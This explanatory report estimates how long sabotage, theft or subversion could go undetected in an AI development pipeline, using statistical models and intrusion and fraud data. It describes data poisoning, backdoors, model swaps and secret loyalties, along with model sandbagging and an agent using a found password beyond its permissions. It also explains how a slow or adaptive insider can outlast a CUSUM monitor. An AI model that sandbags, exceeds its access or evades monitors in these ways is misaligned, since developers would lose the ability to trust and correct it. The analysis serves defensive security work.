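# How long a compromised insider or component could go undetected in an AI development pipeline

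## Who and what can be compromised in an AI development pipeline

An AI development pipeline is the series of steps by which a company turns raw data into a finished AI model, from collecting data through two rounds of training to testing and release. It also includes the staff, outside contractors, software, computers and, increasingly, AI models that those steps depend on. Any of these could be a way to copy the model or alter it before release. Some unauthorized changes should be found quickly, but others may never be found, because a model learns its behaviour from data and nobody can read through it for a line that does not belong, as they might with an ordinary program. How long an unauthorized act goes unnoticed depends first on who commits it, at which step, and what they are trying to achieve.

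### From raw data to release

Claude Opus 5, a language model from July 2026, is a convenient example because its developer, Anthropic, described how it made the model in a system card (the report on safety and capabilities that accompanies a release) and published a separate account of the training data.

The pipeline starts with data collection. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images. The data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from datasets shared on GitHub and Hugging Face, and from pages that Anthropic's own crawler gathered between March 2024 and July 2026. Anthropic also used licensed collections, private datasets from unnamed third parties, printed texts, users' chats and coding sessions (with their permission), and synthetic data (text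 and images that other models generated).

Different people can tamper with each of these. A stranger can edit a web page or upload a code repository without access to the company, and a supplier can change a file before delivering it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how users could provoke bad answers and then give them a thumbs-up, in the hope that the developer trains on the ratings. The report also cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The models in that experiment had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), whereas the largest current models have hundreds of billions or more.

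Anthropic then removes duplicates and runs classifiers, programs that sort wanted from unwanted material. The engineers who write these filters decide what the model learns from, so the filters are a target too. Someone who swaps in a weaker filter, or corrupts the data used to build one, makes it easier for poisoned material from outside to get through.

During pre-training, software adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, until it predicts the collected material well. Engineers write the training code and choose its settings, administrators run the linked computers, and the code relies on software packages that other people wrote. A small change at this stage can have widespread effects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single obscure debugging flag. That fault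 was accidental and obvious, but a saboteur would presumably choose one that was harder to notice.

The training system periodically saves the weights to storage as a checkpoint. Anyone who can write to that storage could attempt what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack, which means training a poisoned version elsewhere and substituting it for the real one. Defenders can compare each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with a trusted copy, but this works poorly during a training run because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed hash to compare against.

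Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It uses smaller, more deliberately chosen datasets of example answers, people's choices between two answers, and exercises that software scores automatically. Researchers design these datasets, and contractors supply much of the human judgement. According to the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so the same platforms are involved in both training and testing a model. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. An attacker with that access can also study the filters and write material to get past them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than data from the open web, but they offer no measurement. Contractors may also gain more access than their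 task requires. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work.

Evaluation determines whether anyone notices that a model was compromised earlier, though it doesn't change the model itself. An employee who weakens a test, or leaks its questions into the training data, can let a faulty model pass. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, with some outside testers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations, including the AI models that act as graders, among the things that a rogue person or model could corrupt. It also discusses sandbagging, in which the model under test deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do.

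To release a model, engineers copy its weights to the machines that answer users and attach a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Swapping the weights at this stage would do damage, and so would changing the system prompt, since the new prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor planted months before.

Developers, however, use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, as Delaney and colleagues point out. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Much of this internal work is building the next model. Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. Some of the synthetic data for Opus 5 came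 from Anthropic models that the company does not sell. A compromised model could therefore pass its faults on to its successor through the code it writes, the data it generates or the answers it grades.

### Who counts as an insider

Security practitioners use the word "insider" in two different senses. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can offer to the management of AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) define a human insider as "a person who betrays trust" by acting in ways that could do harm. They say the definition also works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". For many years Britain's National Protective Security Authority, the government's technical authority in this field, similarly defined an insider as someone who exploited, or intended to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. In 2023 it adopted a much wider definition, which covers anyone who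 has or once had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources. Martin and Mercer remark that this makes everyone an insider.

The wider sense of "insider" is more useful for asking how long a compromise lasts, because a definition that requires betrayal covers only people the company cannot identify until they are discovered. An insider here is anyone or anything with legitimate access to the pipeline, including staff, contractors and AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as editing code or running commands). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also counts theft and sabotage "carried out by models" among insider threats. Delaney and colleagues quote that passage but treat misbehaving models and disloyal staff as separate threats, partly because publishing the defences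 against staff could help a disloyal employee get around them.

Martin and Mercer sort insiders by several characteristics. Three are especially helpful here: whether the insider acts deliberately, whether an outsider directs the act, and whether the insider conceals it.

| Case | Deliberate? | Directed from outside? | Concealed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious employee | Yes | Sometimes, by a foreign state or a criminal group | Usually |
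| Employee whose account someone stole | Only on the thief's part | Yes | Yes, behind the employee's name |
| Careless employee | No | No, though an outsider may exploit the mistake | Rarely |
| AI agent that exceeds its instructions | Disputed | No | Not necessarily |

A malicious employee may hold almost any position. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, and about junior engineers, who handle data and weights directly and attract less attention. According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders became malicious after joining, which limits what background checks at hiring can achieve.

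When an intruder uses a stolen account, the employee has done nothing wrong and the intruder never had legitimate access. Strictly speaking, the intruder is an outsider and the account is a compromised component, meaning a part of the pipeline that an unauthorized party controls or has altered. If a colleague asks about a strange login, an innocent employee can truthfully say that it was someone else, whereas a malicious one will have a cover story ready.

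A careless employee installs a tampered package or approves code without reading it. Usually no one covers this up, and the evidence may be easy to find, but the person best placed to report the problem does not know it exists.

An AI agent can cause trouble without an adversary. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to repair a failing job, and the agent finds a colleague's password in a file and uses it to change a system it had no permission to touch. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though not at a level that affected its decision to release the model. Whether such an agent acts intentionally is disputed. Martin and Mercer deny that language models have deceitful intent in the human sense, but they accept that a goal may implicitly require deception, or that deceptive behaviour may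 emerge without anyone asking for it. The dispute can be left open here because using the password was unauthorized regardless of intent, and the company might overlook it for just as long.

### Theft, sabotage and subversion

Information security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret, integrity means data and systems are free from unauthorized changes, and availability means a service works when people need it. Loss of availability is usually noticed because customers complain. The harms that could go undetected for a long time are theft, which breaches confidentiality, and sabotage and subversion, which breach integrity. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which degrades a model, from subversion, which makes the model serve someone else's aims while it appears to work normally.

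Banerjee and Aarne set aside attacks that only slow down the training infrastructure, but these are also sabotage because they degrade training. Delaney and colleagues use "sabotage" more broadly, for nearly any interference with internal research, including manipulating later models. The narrower sense is better here because sabotage and subversion leave different evidence.

Theft does not change the original model, so testing the model cannot reveal the theft. But to take the weights, someone has to move a very large amount of data across the network or onto a physical device, and that transfer may be recorded. The theft may still go undetected if the company keeps no such record or if the thief's job involves copying weights every day. Theft is also harder to detect this way when the secret is not a file, since a researcher can memorize a training method.

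Sabotage shows up in the results, when a model scores worse or a training run costs more than it should. Adding random noise to the weights, for example, sharply raises the model's recorded error compared with earlier checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne therefore consider the sabotage of a model relatively easy to detect. That seems right for a large and sudden loss of capability. It is less convincing for a small one, because machine learning experiments often disappoint for innocent reasons, and there is usually no untouched version of the same run for comparison. Delaney and colleagues are more pessimistic, warning that interference with research could compound over time and be hard to detect. The two judgements are compatible, since a company has benchmarks for its finished model but much less evidence to help it recognise a slightly wrong answer from a safety experiment.

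Subversion may leave neither kind of evidence, because nobody needs to copy anything out of the company and the model can do as well as expected on every test that lacks the trigger. The poisoned training examples may survive in storage, but Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which a model acquired a backdoor even though neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour appeared anywhere in the data. They illustrate the danger with a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which a subverted coding model plants vulnerabilities across American software for nine months before its developer finds out. The nine-month figure is invented and is not an estimate.

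Some subversion is easier to detect. Anyone who asks a model enough political questions will notice if it favours one government in all its answers. Backdoors and secret loyalties are harder to find. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance a particular party's interests. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on someone's behalf without needing a trigger, and they think current models are incapable of this. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, uses a broader definition that requires only that a model advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing it. The paper argues that researchers can already train simple models that meet this definition and escape black-box auditing, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. Much of the apparent disagreement about how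 near the danger is comes from this difference in definition.

### A contractor who supplies wrong labels

A contractor hired to compare two answers and mark the better one could occasionally mark the worse one knowingly. Each error would be slight and could pass for an honest difference of opinion.

The contractor is an insider because they have legitimate access to the labelling tool. But the wide definition cannot settle whether the contractor has done anything wrong, because the company authorized them to enter labels. The older British definition works better here because it refers to unauthorized purposes. The company authorized honest judgements, so a label the contractor knows to be false is unauthorized. Authorization has to cover the act as well as the person, since otherwise training data would count as untampered with whenever an authorized person entered it.

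Deliberate mislabelling by a contractor is sabotage if the aim is to make the model worse, and attempted subversion if the false labels consistently favour answers that flatter a certain company or government. A contractor who clicks at random to finish sooner is also acting deliberately and dishonestly, and may well degrade the model, but this is better described as misconduct because degrading the model was not the aim. A single label looks the same in all three cases. Only a pattern across many labels could distinguish them, and the company may already have trained on the labels by the time there are enough to show a pattern.

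## What detection time measures and how to calculate it

Detection time runs from the first unauthorized act to when the organization first recognizes that act as unauthorized. For the contractor who enters false labels, it starts with the first label they know to be wrong. Published figures often use other start or end points, so two figures for the same incident can differ by months.

### Where the interval starts and ends

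The timeline in VERIS's *Response*, part of a shared vocabulary for recording security incidents, separates the first malicious action, such as an outsider scanning a network for weak points, from the initial compromise. The initial compromise is when data or equipment first loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability. VERIS recommends it as the main date for statistics and measures the time to discovery from there. Detection time starts with the first unauthorized act, which may come earlier. If an engineer spends two weeks guessing a colleague's password before getting in, detection time starts two weeks before the initial compromise.

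The clock for a tampered component should start when the component enters the AI developer's pipeline. If a stranger alters a software package in January and the developer installs it in March, the clock should start in March, because nothing in the developer's own pipeline was compromised before then. Likewise, the clock for a poisoned web page starts when the developer collects the page. Banerjee's fictional account of a subverted coding model shows how the choice of start changes the result. Its nine months run roughly from the model's release, but the attackers stole employees' credentials before the training run began, so the detection time would be longer than nine months.

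The end of the interval causes more confusion, as this invented case shows. An engineer at an AI developer starts secretly altering the example answers the company uses in post-training. On day 40, a monitoring program flags unusual changes from an account several engineers share, and an analyst closes the alert as routine. On day 130, a colleague compares the dataset with an old backup and realizes that someone changed it without approval. On day 151, investigators work out who was using the shared account. By day 158, the company has revoked the engineer's access and withdrawn the affected model. On day 240, the investigators finish listing every dataset and model the engineer affected.

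| Event | Days since the first act |
|---|---|
| A monitor raises the first alert | 40 |
| A colleague recognizes the changes as unauthorized | 130 |
| Investigators identify the engineer | 151 |
| The company contains the incident | 158 |
| Investigators know the full extent | 240 |

The detection time is 130 days, although someone could quote any of these five numbers as the time it took to discover the incident. The alert on day 40 does not count because the analyst who read it did not recognize what it showed.

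Alerts can stay unresolved for much longer than that. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they use accounts of what enters and leaves a plant to check whether anyone has diverted material. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, discrepancies in the accounts at plutonium plants in Japan and Europe have gone unresolved for years or decades. An unexplained discrepancy doesn't prove theft, but if one of these had been a theft, the first alert would have come years before anyone recognized the theft.

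The events may not happen in the order the table lists them. A company can contain an incident by freezing a shared account before it knows who was using it. Someone who walks in on the act, for example, may recognize it and identify the culprit at the same moment.

Different fields also use different end points under similar names. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, defines dwell time as lasting until the intruder is "detected and removed", which would give 158 days in the invented case. Incident responders more often use the term for detection time alone. "Time to contain" could mean the 158 days from the first act or the 28 days from recognition. *Using Response Time Metrics to Drive Incident Response Preparedness Response Improvement* (Hoffman, 2018) avoids this ambiguity by giving separate averages for detecting an incident, containing it, investigating it fully and notifying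 the people affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines "detection time" as the maximum time that may elapse between a diversion and its detection, according to the definition reproduced in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. This is a limit for inspectors to meet and doesn't measure how long past diversions lasted.

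### A constant daily chance of discovery

How long an act goes undetected depends partly on how the company might find it. Three simple models cover discovery by luck, periodic audit and continuous monitoring. The inputs below are illustrative and do not come from any AI developer.

Discovery by luck is the easiest to model. Suppose the chance that someone stumbles on the act, for example by opening the altered file, is p every day. The probability that the act is still undiscovered after n days is (1 − p)ⁿ. The mean detection time is 1/p days, and the median, by which half of such acts have been discovered, is about 0.693/p days (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2).

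If p, the daily chance of detection, is 0.5%, the mean time to detection is 200 days and the median is about 139. The mean is higher because a minority of cases last a very long time. About 16% are still undiscovered after a year and nearly 3% after two years. Because p stays the same each day in this model, an insider who has gone unnoticed for 200 days will remain so for another 200 on average.

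Additional routes to discovery shorten the interval, because their chances roughly add. If a colleague has a 0.5% chance of noticing each day and a customer has a separate 0.5% chance, the mean falls to about 100 days. This calculation holds only if the routes are independent. A backdoor that behaves normally without its trigger could get past both the colleague and the customer for the same reason.

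The model's weakest assumption is that p is the same for every act, when some acts are far easier to find than others. Suppose half of all acts have a 5% daily chance of discovery and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The mean detection time for the mixture is 510 days, but the median is only 57, because most of the easy cases are found within weeks. After 100 days, more than 99% of the undiscovered cases are of the difficult kind, so the memoryless property fails for the mixture, and an act that has already lasted a long time is likely to last much longer. A company can therefore have a low median detection time and still take years to find some insiders.

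### Periodic audits

Suppose the company audits its datasets every T days and each audit catches the act with probability q. If the act begins at a random point between audits, the first audit comes T/2 days later on average. Catching the act takes 1/q audits on average, which adds an average of 1/q − 1 intervals of T days after the first audit. The mean delay is therefore T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2) days.

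With an audit every 90 days and a 30% chance that each audit detects a given act, the mean delay before detection is 255 days. A perfect audit on the same schedule would reduce it to 45 days. With the 30% audits, about 24% of acts would still be undetected after four audits, or roughly a year.

A company that can afford only one improvement can use the formula to compare more frequent audits with better ones. Auditing every 45 days instead of every 90 cuts the mean detection time from 255 days to about 128. Keeping the 90-day schedule but doubling the success rate to 60% cuts it to 105 days. In this example, better audits reduce the mean somewhat more, and they interrupt people's work less often than more frequent audits would.

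The formula may be too optimistic in two ways. First, an insider who knows the schedule can begin the day after an audit, which raises the mean from 255 days to 300. A short act could start and finish between two audits, and if it leaves no trace, q is effectively zero. Second, the formula assumes that each audit has the same chance of catching the act, even after earlier audits have missed it. Suppose auditors use the same checklist each quarter, and it covers 30% of the ways to tamper with a dataset. They would catch those 30% at the first audit and never catch the rest. An audit of a new act would still succeed 30% of the time on average, but the mean delay would be infinite. A company that varies its methods between audits comes closer to meeting the formula's assumption.

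### Continuous monitoring and the CUSUM test

An audit produces a decision on a fixed date, whereas a monitor can produce one after every new observation. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* similarly compares a single test of a year's accounts with frequent testing as the data arrive, and favours the second approach for accounts that operators update almost in real time.

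Innocent people also have unusual days, so a monitor that raises an alarm at small deviations will overwhelm analysts with false alarms. Limiting alarms to large deviations reduces false alarms but lets a careful insider go unnoticed. Statisticians call the general problem quickest change detection, which means detecting a change in a stream of data as soon as possible while keeping false alarms acceptably rare.

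*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the problem to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's early method raised an alarm whenever a measurement fell outside set limits. It ignored earlier measurements, so it was slow to find small, lasting changes. In 1954, E. S. Page's *Continuous Inspection Schemes* introduced the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM.

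To apply a CUSUM test to staff, a program could count the files each engineer opens each day and convert each daily count into a score. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the count's probability if the engineer is guilty to its probability if the engineer is innocent, so it is positive when the count is more typical of guilt and negative when it is more typical of innocence. The program adds each day's score to a running total for that engineer, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold.

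While an engineer is innocent, the scores are negative on average, so the total stays near zero. Once the engineer starts stealing files, the scores become positive on average and the total climbs. Its average daily gain, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information a day's observation gives for telling guilty behaviour from normal behaviour. If the two were identical, D would be zero and the total would never climb reliably.

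The delay is then roughly the height of the threshold divided by the speed of the climb. A threshold equal to the natural logarithm of the desired time between false alarms is high enough to guarantee that time on average. So:

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / D

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that the delay of Page's test approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare. He judged each test by its average delay under the worst possible history before the change. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the test is optimal by the same standard even when false alarms are not rare. The formula therefore describes what the best possible monitor could do with a given stream of data, and a worse monitor would take longer.

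If a company has 5,000 staff and its analysts can tolerate one false alarm a week in total, the monitor may raise a false alarm about any one person only once every 5,000 weeks, which is 35,000 days or about 96 years. The natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.46. If D is 0.05, the formula gives a delay of about 209 days.

For a measurement that follows a bell curve, Halme and Koivunen give D = μ²/2, where μ is the change in the average, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how much values vary). A D of 0.05 therefore corresponds to a shift of about 0.32 standard deviations. If engineers normally open 100 files a day with a standard deviation of 30, the guilty engineer opens between 109 and 110 on average, a difference nobody would notice on a single day. A Shewhart-style limit set to the same rate of false alarms would take about 26 years on average to catch it.

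Because the formula uses a logarithm, allowing more false alarms speeds up detection surprisingly little. If analysts accept one false alarm a day instead of one a week, the delay falls only from 209 days to about 170. For the same reason, a company with ten times the staff and the same weekly limit would need only 46 more days. Doubling D halves the delay, so a company would usually gain more from finding a more revealing signal than from asking its analysts to read more alerts.

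*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th observation. The rise is invisible on a graph of the raw data. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM test raised an alarm 60 observations after the change, which would be two months if the observations were daily. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it caused a false alarm at observation 112. This was a single simulated run, and another run could give a very different delay.

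### Why acting slowly delays discovery

An insider who takes fewer files each day looks more like an innocent colleague, which lowers D. D depends on the square of the shift, so halving the shift cuts D to a quarter. If the engineer opens about five extra files a day instead of nine or ten, D falls from 0.05 to 0.0125 and the formula's delay rises from 209 days to about 837.

At half the original pace, the engineer opens about 4,000 extra files before the alarm, compared with about 2,000 before. Halving the daily theft doubles the time needed to steal a given amount but quadruples the time before the alarm. So a patient insider with no deadline has an advantage over this kind of monitor.

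Specialists in nuclear security have worried about slow theft for decades. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compared Page's test with other sequential tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and measured the expected time to detect a loss separately from the probability of detecting an abrupt one. *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017) called for a quantitative and timely way of detecting protracted theft by insiders. Nuclear operators know what they are counting, and an AI developer can count copied files, but it is less obvious what to count when an insider is writing slightly misleading training examples.

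### What the CUSUM formula leaves out

The 209 days is the time to the first alert. An analyst then has to read that alert among weekly false ones and recognize what it means. In the invented case, this took another 90 days and happened only because a colleague found the changes independently.

The basic formula also depends on assumptions that fit a factory better than an office. It treats each day's observation as independent of the day before, but an engineer with a deadline may open hundreds of files every day for a fortnight. Xie and colleagues describe extensions to dependent data that replace D with a long-run average, but these still require a model of the dependence. The formula also assumes a single lasting change in behaviour. An insider who acts on one day a month, or for only one week, may leave too little evidence for the total to reach the threshold. An insider who was malicious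 from the first day shows no change, so the monitor could only compare that person with colleagues.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the company knows what guilty behaviour looks like. It can estimate normal behaviour from its records, but it may never have seen an insider. One remedy in Xie and colleagues' review is to calculate the score for a range of possible guilty behaviours and use whichever fits the data best. This usually takes much more computation, because the program can no longer just update yesterday's total. The remedy also does not help if the insider's conduct lies outside the range or affects something the company does not measure.

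Lorden's result also assumes that the insider does not adjust to the monitor. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, show that an adversary who adapts to the permitted rate of false alarms can make the delay grow in proportion to the time between false alarms rather than to its logarithm. For a company that allows one false alarm per person every 96 years, a delay of that order would mean no detection in practice.

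The formula is a limiting result, and it overstates the delay when D is as small as 0.05. Setting the threshold at the logarithm of 35,000 makes false alarms much rarer than the company asked for, so it could use a lower threshold, normally found by simulation. A finer approximation for small shifts gives about 130 days instead of 209, and about 410 instead of 837 for the slower engineer. The slower engineer still steals more before the alarm, but about 1.6 times as much instead of twice as much.

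### Why published figures run short

All three models start from the act and estimate when someone will find it. Published figures, including the median detection times for insiders and intruders in other fields, are biased because they are drawn only from cases that were discovered.

The most obvious problem is that undetected cases cannot be reported. In his essay on AI integrity, Banerjee notes that he knows of few successful sabotage operations between states and suggests that this may reflect survivorship bias, since the most successful operations are the ones we never hear about. He adds that victims are reluctant to publicize a compromise. This reluctance has a less certain effect on the averages than undetected cases do, because companies may hide long, embarrassing cases but may also decide that short ones are not worth reporting.

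A second bias would exist even if every act were eventually discovered. In the model with a 0.5% daily chance of discovery, the true mean is 200 days and the true median is 139. Suppose acts began at a steady rate over the past two years, and a researcher collects every one discovered so far. An act that began last month can appear in the data only if someone found it within a month. About 27% of the acts are still undiscovered, and these disproportionately have long detection times. The researcher would therefore report a mean of about 134 days and a median of about 99.

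Sorting cases by the year of discovery removes this problem only if acts have started at a steady rate for a long time. When the number of acts is growing, most of them are recent, so the discoveries in any year include too many short cases. If the number of acts doubled every year, the mean detection time among new discoveries would be about 145 days instead of 200. This could matter especially for AI agents, because a developer that began using them a year ago cannot yet have had a case that lasted two years.

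Poor records also make measured detection times too short. If a company keeps its access logs for only 90 days, investigators may have to date the first act from the oldest surviving entry, and a two-year compromise could be recorded as lasting three months.

A company that searches all its accounts on a single day introduces the opposite bias, because it finds the acts in progress that day, and long acts are more likely than short ones to be among them. In the model with a 200-day mean, the acts in progress on a given day will last 400 days on average if nobody searches for them. A sudden increase in long cases may therefore reflect a better search rather than a worse problem. Undiscovered cases still seem likely to affect published figures as a whole more than this bias does, because most organizations do not search everything at once.

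### What survival analysis can and cannot repair

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. Its best-known use is for studies that end before the event has happened to everyone. A patient who is still alive when a five-year study ends is called a censored case, and still provides information because the researchers know the patient survived at least five years.

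An undiscovered insider is missing from the data altogether, because the researcher does not know the case exists. Statisticians call this truncation. It differs from the censoring described above, where the researcher knows of the case and its start date. If the researcher knows when each discovered act began and when it was found, statistical methods can correct for recent acts having had less time to be discovered. In the two-year example, this could recover much of the true pattern of durations up to two years.

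It could not show what happens after two years without a further assumption, such as a constant daily chance of discovery. Nor could it show how many acts will never be discovered. A set of 100 acts that are all eventually discovered, with a median detection time of 139 days, would produce the same data as a set that also included 100 acts that are impossible to discover. In the second set, half of all acts would never be discovered, and the true detection time would have no finite mean. No statistical method can distinguish the two sets using only the discovered acts. This is a serious limitation for subverted models, because a backdoor whose trigger never appears during testing could easily be impossible to discover.

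A company can avoid the problem by planting the acts itself. Suppose a security team secretly makes 20 harmless but unauthorized changes to datasets and waits 90 days. The staff find 12 of them, after 40 days on average, and miss the other eight. Because the team knows about the eight misses, it can treat them as censored instead of averaging only the discoveries, which would give a detection time of 40 days. The 12 discovered changes went unnoticed for a total of 480 days, and the eight misses for 90 days each, or 720 days in total. Twelve discoveries in 1,200 days gives a 1% daily chance of detecting each change, so the estimated mean detection time is 100 days.

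That estimate holds only if the chance of detection is the same each day, and it is uncertain because 20 changes is a small sample. It also covers only the kinds of change that the security team thought to make. If real insiders use subtler methods, their acts will go undetected for longer than estimated.

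## How long insiders and intruders go unnoticed in other fields

Investigators have measured how long computer intruders, dishonest employees and spies went unnoticed. Typical figures run from two weeks for network intruders as a whole to almost 32 months for one set of frauds in the American financial sector. The figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. All of the studies cover only discovered cases, so they probably understate how long such acts last.

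### Intruders in computer networks

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

That figure is low partly because many of the intruders wanted the victim to notice them. A ransomware gang locks its victim's files and demands money to unlock them, so it eventually has to reveal itself. In ransomware cases, the victim learned of the compromise from the attacker 44% of the time, from its own staff or systems 41%, and from another outside party 15%. Across all of Mandiant's investigations, organizations heard from the attacker in 14% of cases, found the first evidence themselves in 52%, and heard from another outside party in 34%.

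Intruders who wanted to stay hidden went undetected much longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false identities. These workers count as insiders here because their employers gave them access. If the lie at hiring counts as the first unauthorized act, their detection time starts before their first day at work.

The longest figure Mandiant gives is 393 days, the average length of intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives an intruder hidden access to a machine. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains that intruders install it on network equipment, which usually cannot run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers. BRICKSTORM runs in memory, and the equipment has little storage, so investigators find few traces. The 393 days is a mean, so it is not directly comparable with the medians.

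Mandiant's sample includes only organizations that called in investigators. It leaves out companies that handled a simple intrusion themselves, which would probably lower the median, and companies that never noticed one, which would raise it. The mix of attackers also changes from year to year. Espionage groups rose from 8% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean workers, so companies didn't necessarily become worse at finding the same kind of intruder.

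### When the logs are shorter than the intrusion

Many organizations keep their logs, the automatic records of who connected to what and when, for 90 days. If one of them discovers an intrusion after 393 days, it has no record of the first 303. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's sample went unnoticed for 122 days, so for at least half of them, 90-day logs would no longer have covered the start of the intrusion when it was discovered.

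The missing months usually include the break-in, so investigators cannot tell how the intruder got in or whether the same route is still open. They also may not know what the intruder took. Mandiant warns that organizations in this position may have to assume the worst case and disclose it. Some intruders make the investigation harder by clearing logs and disguising changes to files.

Suppose an AI developer finds out in December that someone has been using an engineer's account to alter training examples for 13 months. If the developer keeps access logs for only 90 days, it can trace the changes made since September but not the earlier ones, which may already have been used to train released models. Unless other records survive, such as old copies of the datasets, the developer would have to treat everything the account could reach as suspect.

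Mandiant recommends sending logs to central storage as soon as a device produces them, keeping them well beyond 90 days, and raising an alarm if a device unexpectedly stops sending them. Keeping logs longer would let investigators work out when an intrusion began and what it affected, though it would not necessarily help anyone notice the intruder sooner.

### Fraud by employees and managers

Fraud provides more detailed evidence about insiders. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, but 22% lasted more than two years and 5% more than five.

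The association asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Choosing the largest case probably makes the median duration too long for an ordinary fraud, because large frauds tend to last longer. Frauds found within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. Leaving out undiscovered and unsolved frauds probably makes the median too short, and the survey data can't establish which effect is larger.

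Fraud by senior people went undetected for longer, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Seniority may itself delay discovery, since an executive can override a control or discourage questions, but senior people may also commit kinds of fraud that are harder to find. The median duration was 12 months whether one, two or more people took part.

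A much smaller study, *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), found longer durations. It examined 80 fraud cases from the files of the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. Most of the victims were banks and other financial businesses. On average, the fraud went undetected for almost 32 months.

That average covers only 47 of the study's 80 cases. Thirteen of the 80 involved only outsiders, and the researchers had the necessary dates for 47 of the 67 insider cases. Other figures in the study imply a shorter average. Eighteen cases involving personal data lasted 19 months on average, and 43 without it lasted 27, which works out at about 25 months across the 61 cases. The medians were lower, at 6 months with personal data and 19 without.

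Managers' frauds lasted longer here too, averaging 33 months compared with 18 for other employees. Among the non-managers, frauds by the six accountants averaged 41 months and those by the 14 customer service workers averaged 10. Frauds by technical staff, who have most in common with an AI developer's engineers, averaged 26 months, but there were only four of them.

Nearly all the insiders had convictions, and Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that prosecuted cases may be unusual. A company is more likely to involve the police when it has lost a lot of money and has a realistic chance of recovering it. If a manager discovers a small fraud in its first week, the company may quietly dismiss the employee without the case ever reaching the Secret Service.

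In one of their cases, a temporary bank employee stole 12 bags of deposits in three months by putting fake bags in the vault. All 12 customers complained that their money had not reached their accounts, but the bank did not investigate until the twelfth complaint. The first 11 complaints count as detection only if someone at the bank recognized them as signs of theft.

### How fraud comes to light

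Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, far more than internal audit (15%) or management review (13%). Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors supplied about a third. Surveillance and automated transaction monitoring together exposed only about 5% of the frauds.

Cummings and colleagues also found that software exposed few frauds. Among the cases where they knew how the fraud came to light, audits had exposed 41%, customers' complaints, colleagues' suspicions and other non-technical methods 39%, and fraud-monitoring software 6%. They caution that software may have stopped other frauds before they did any damage, and those would not appear in the sample.

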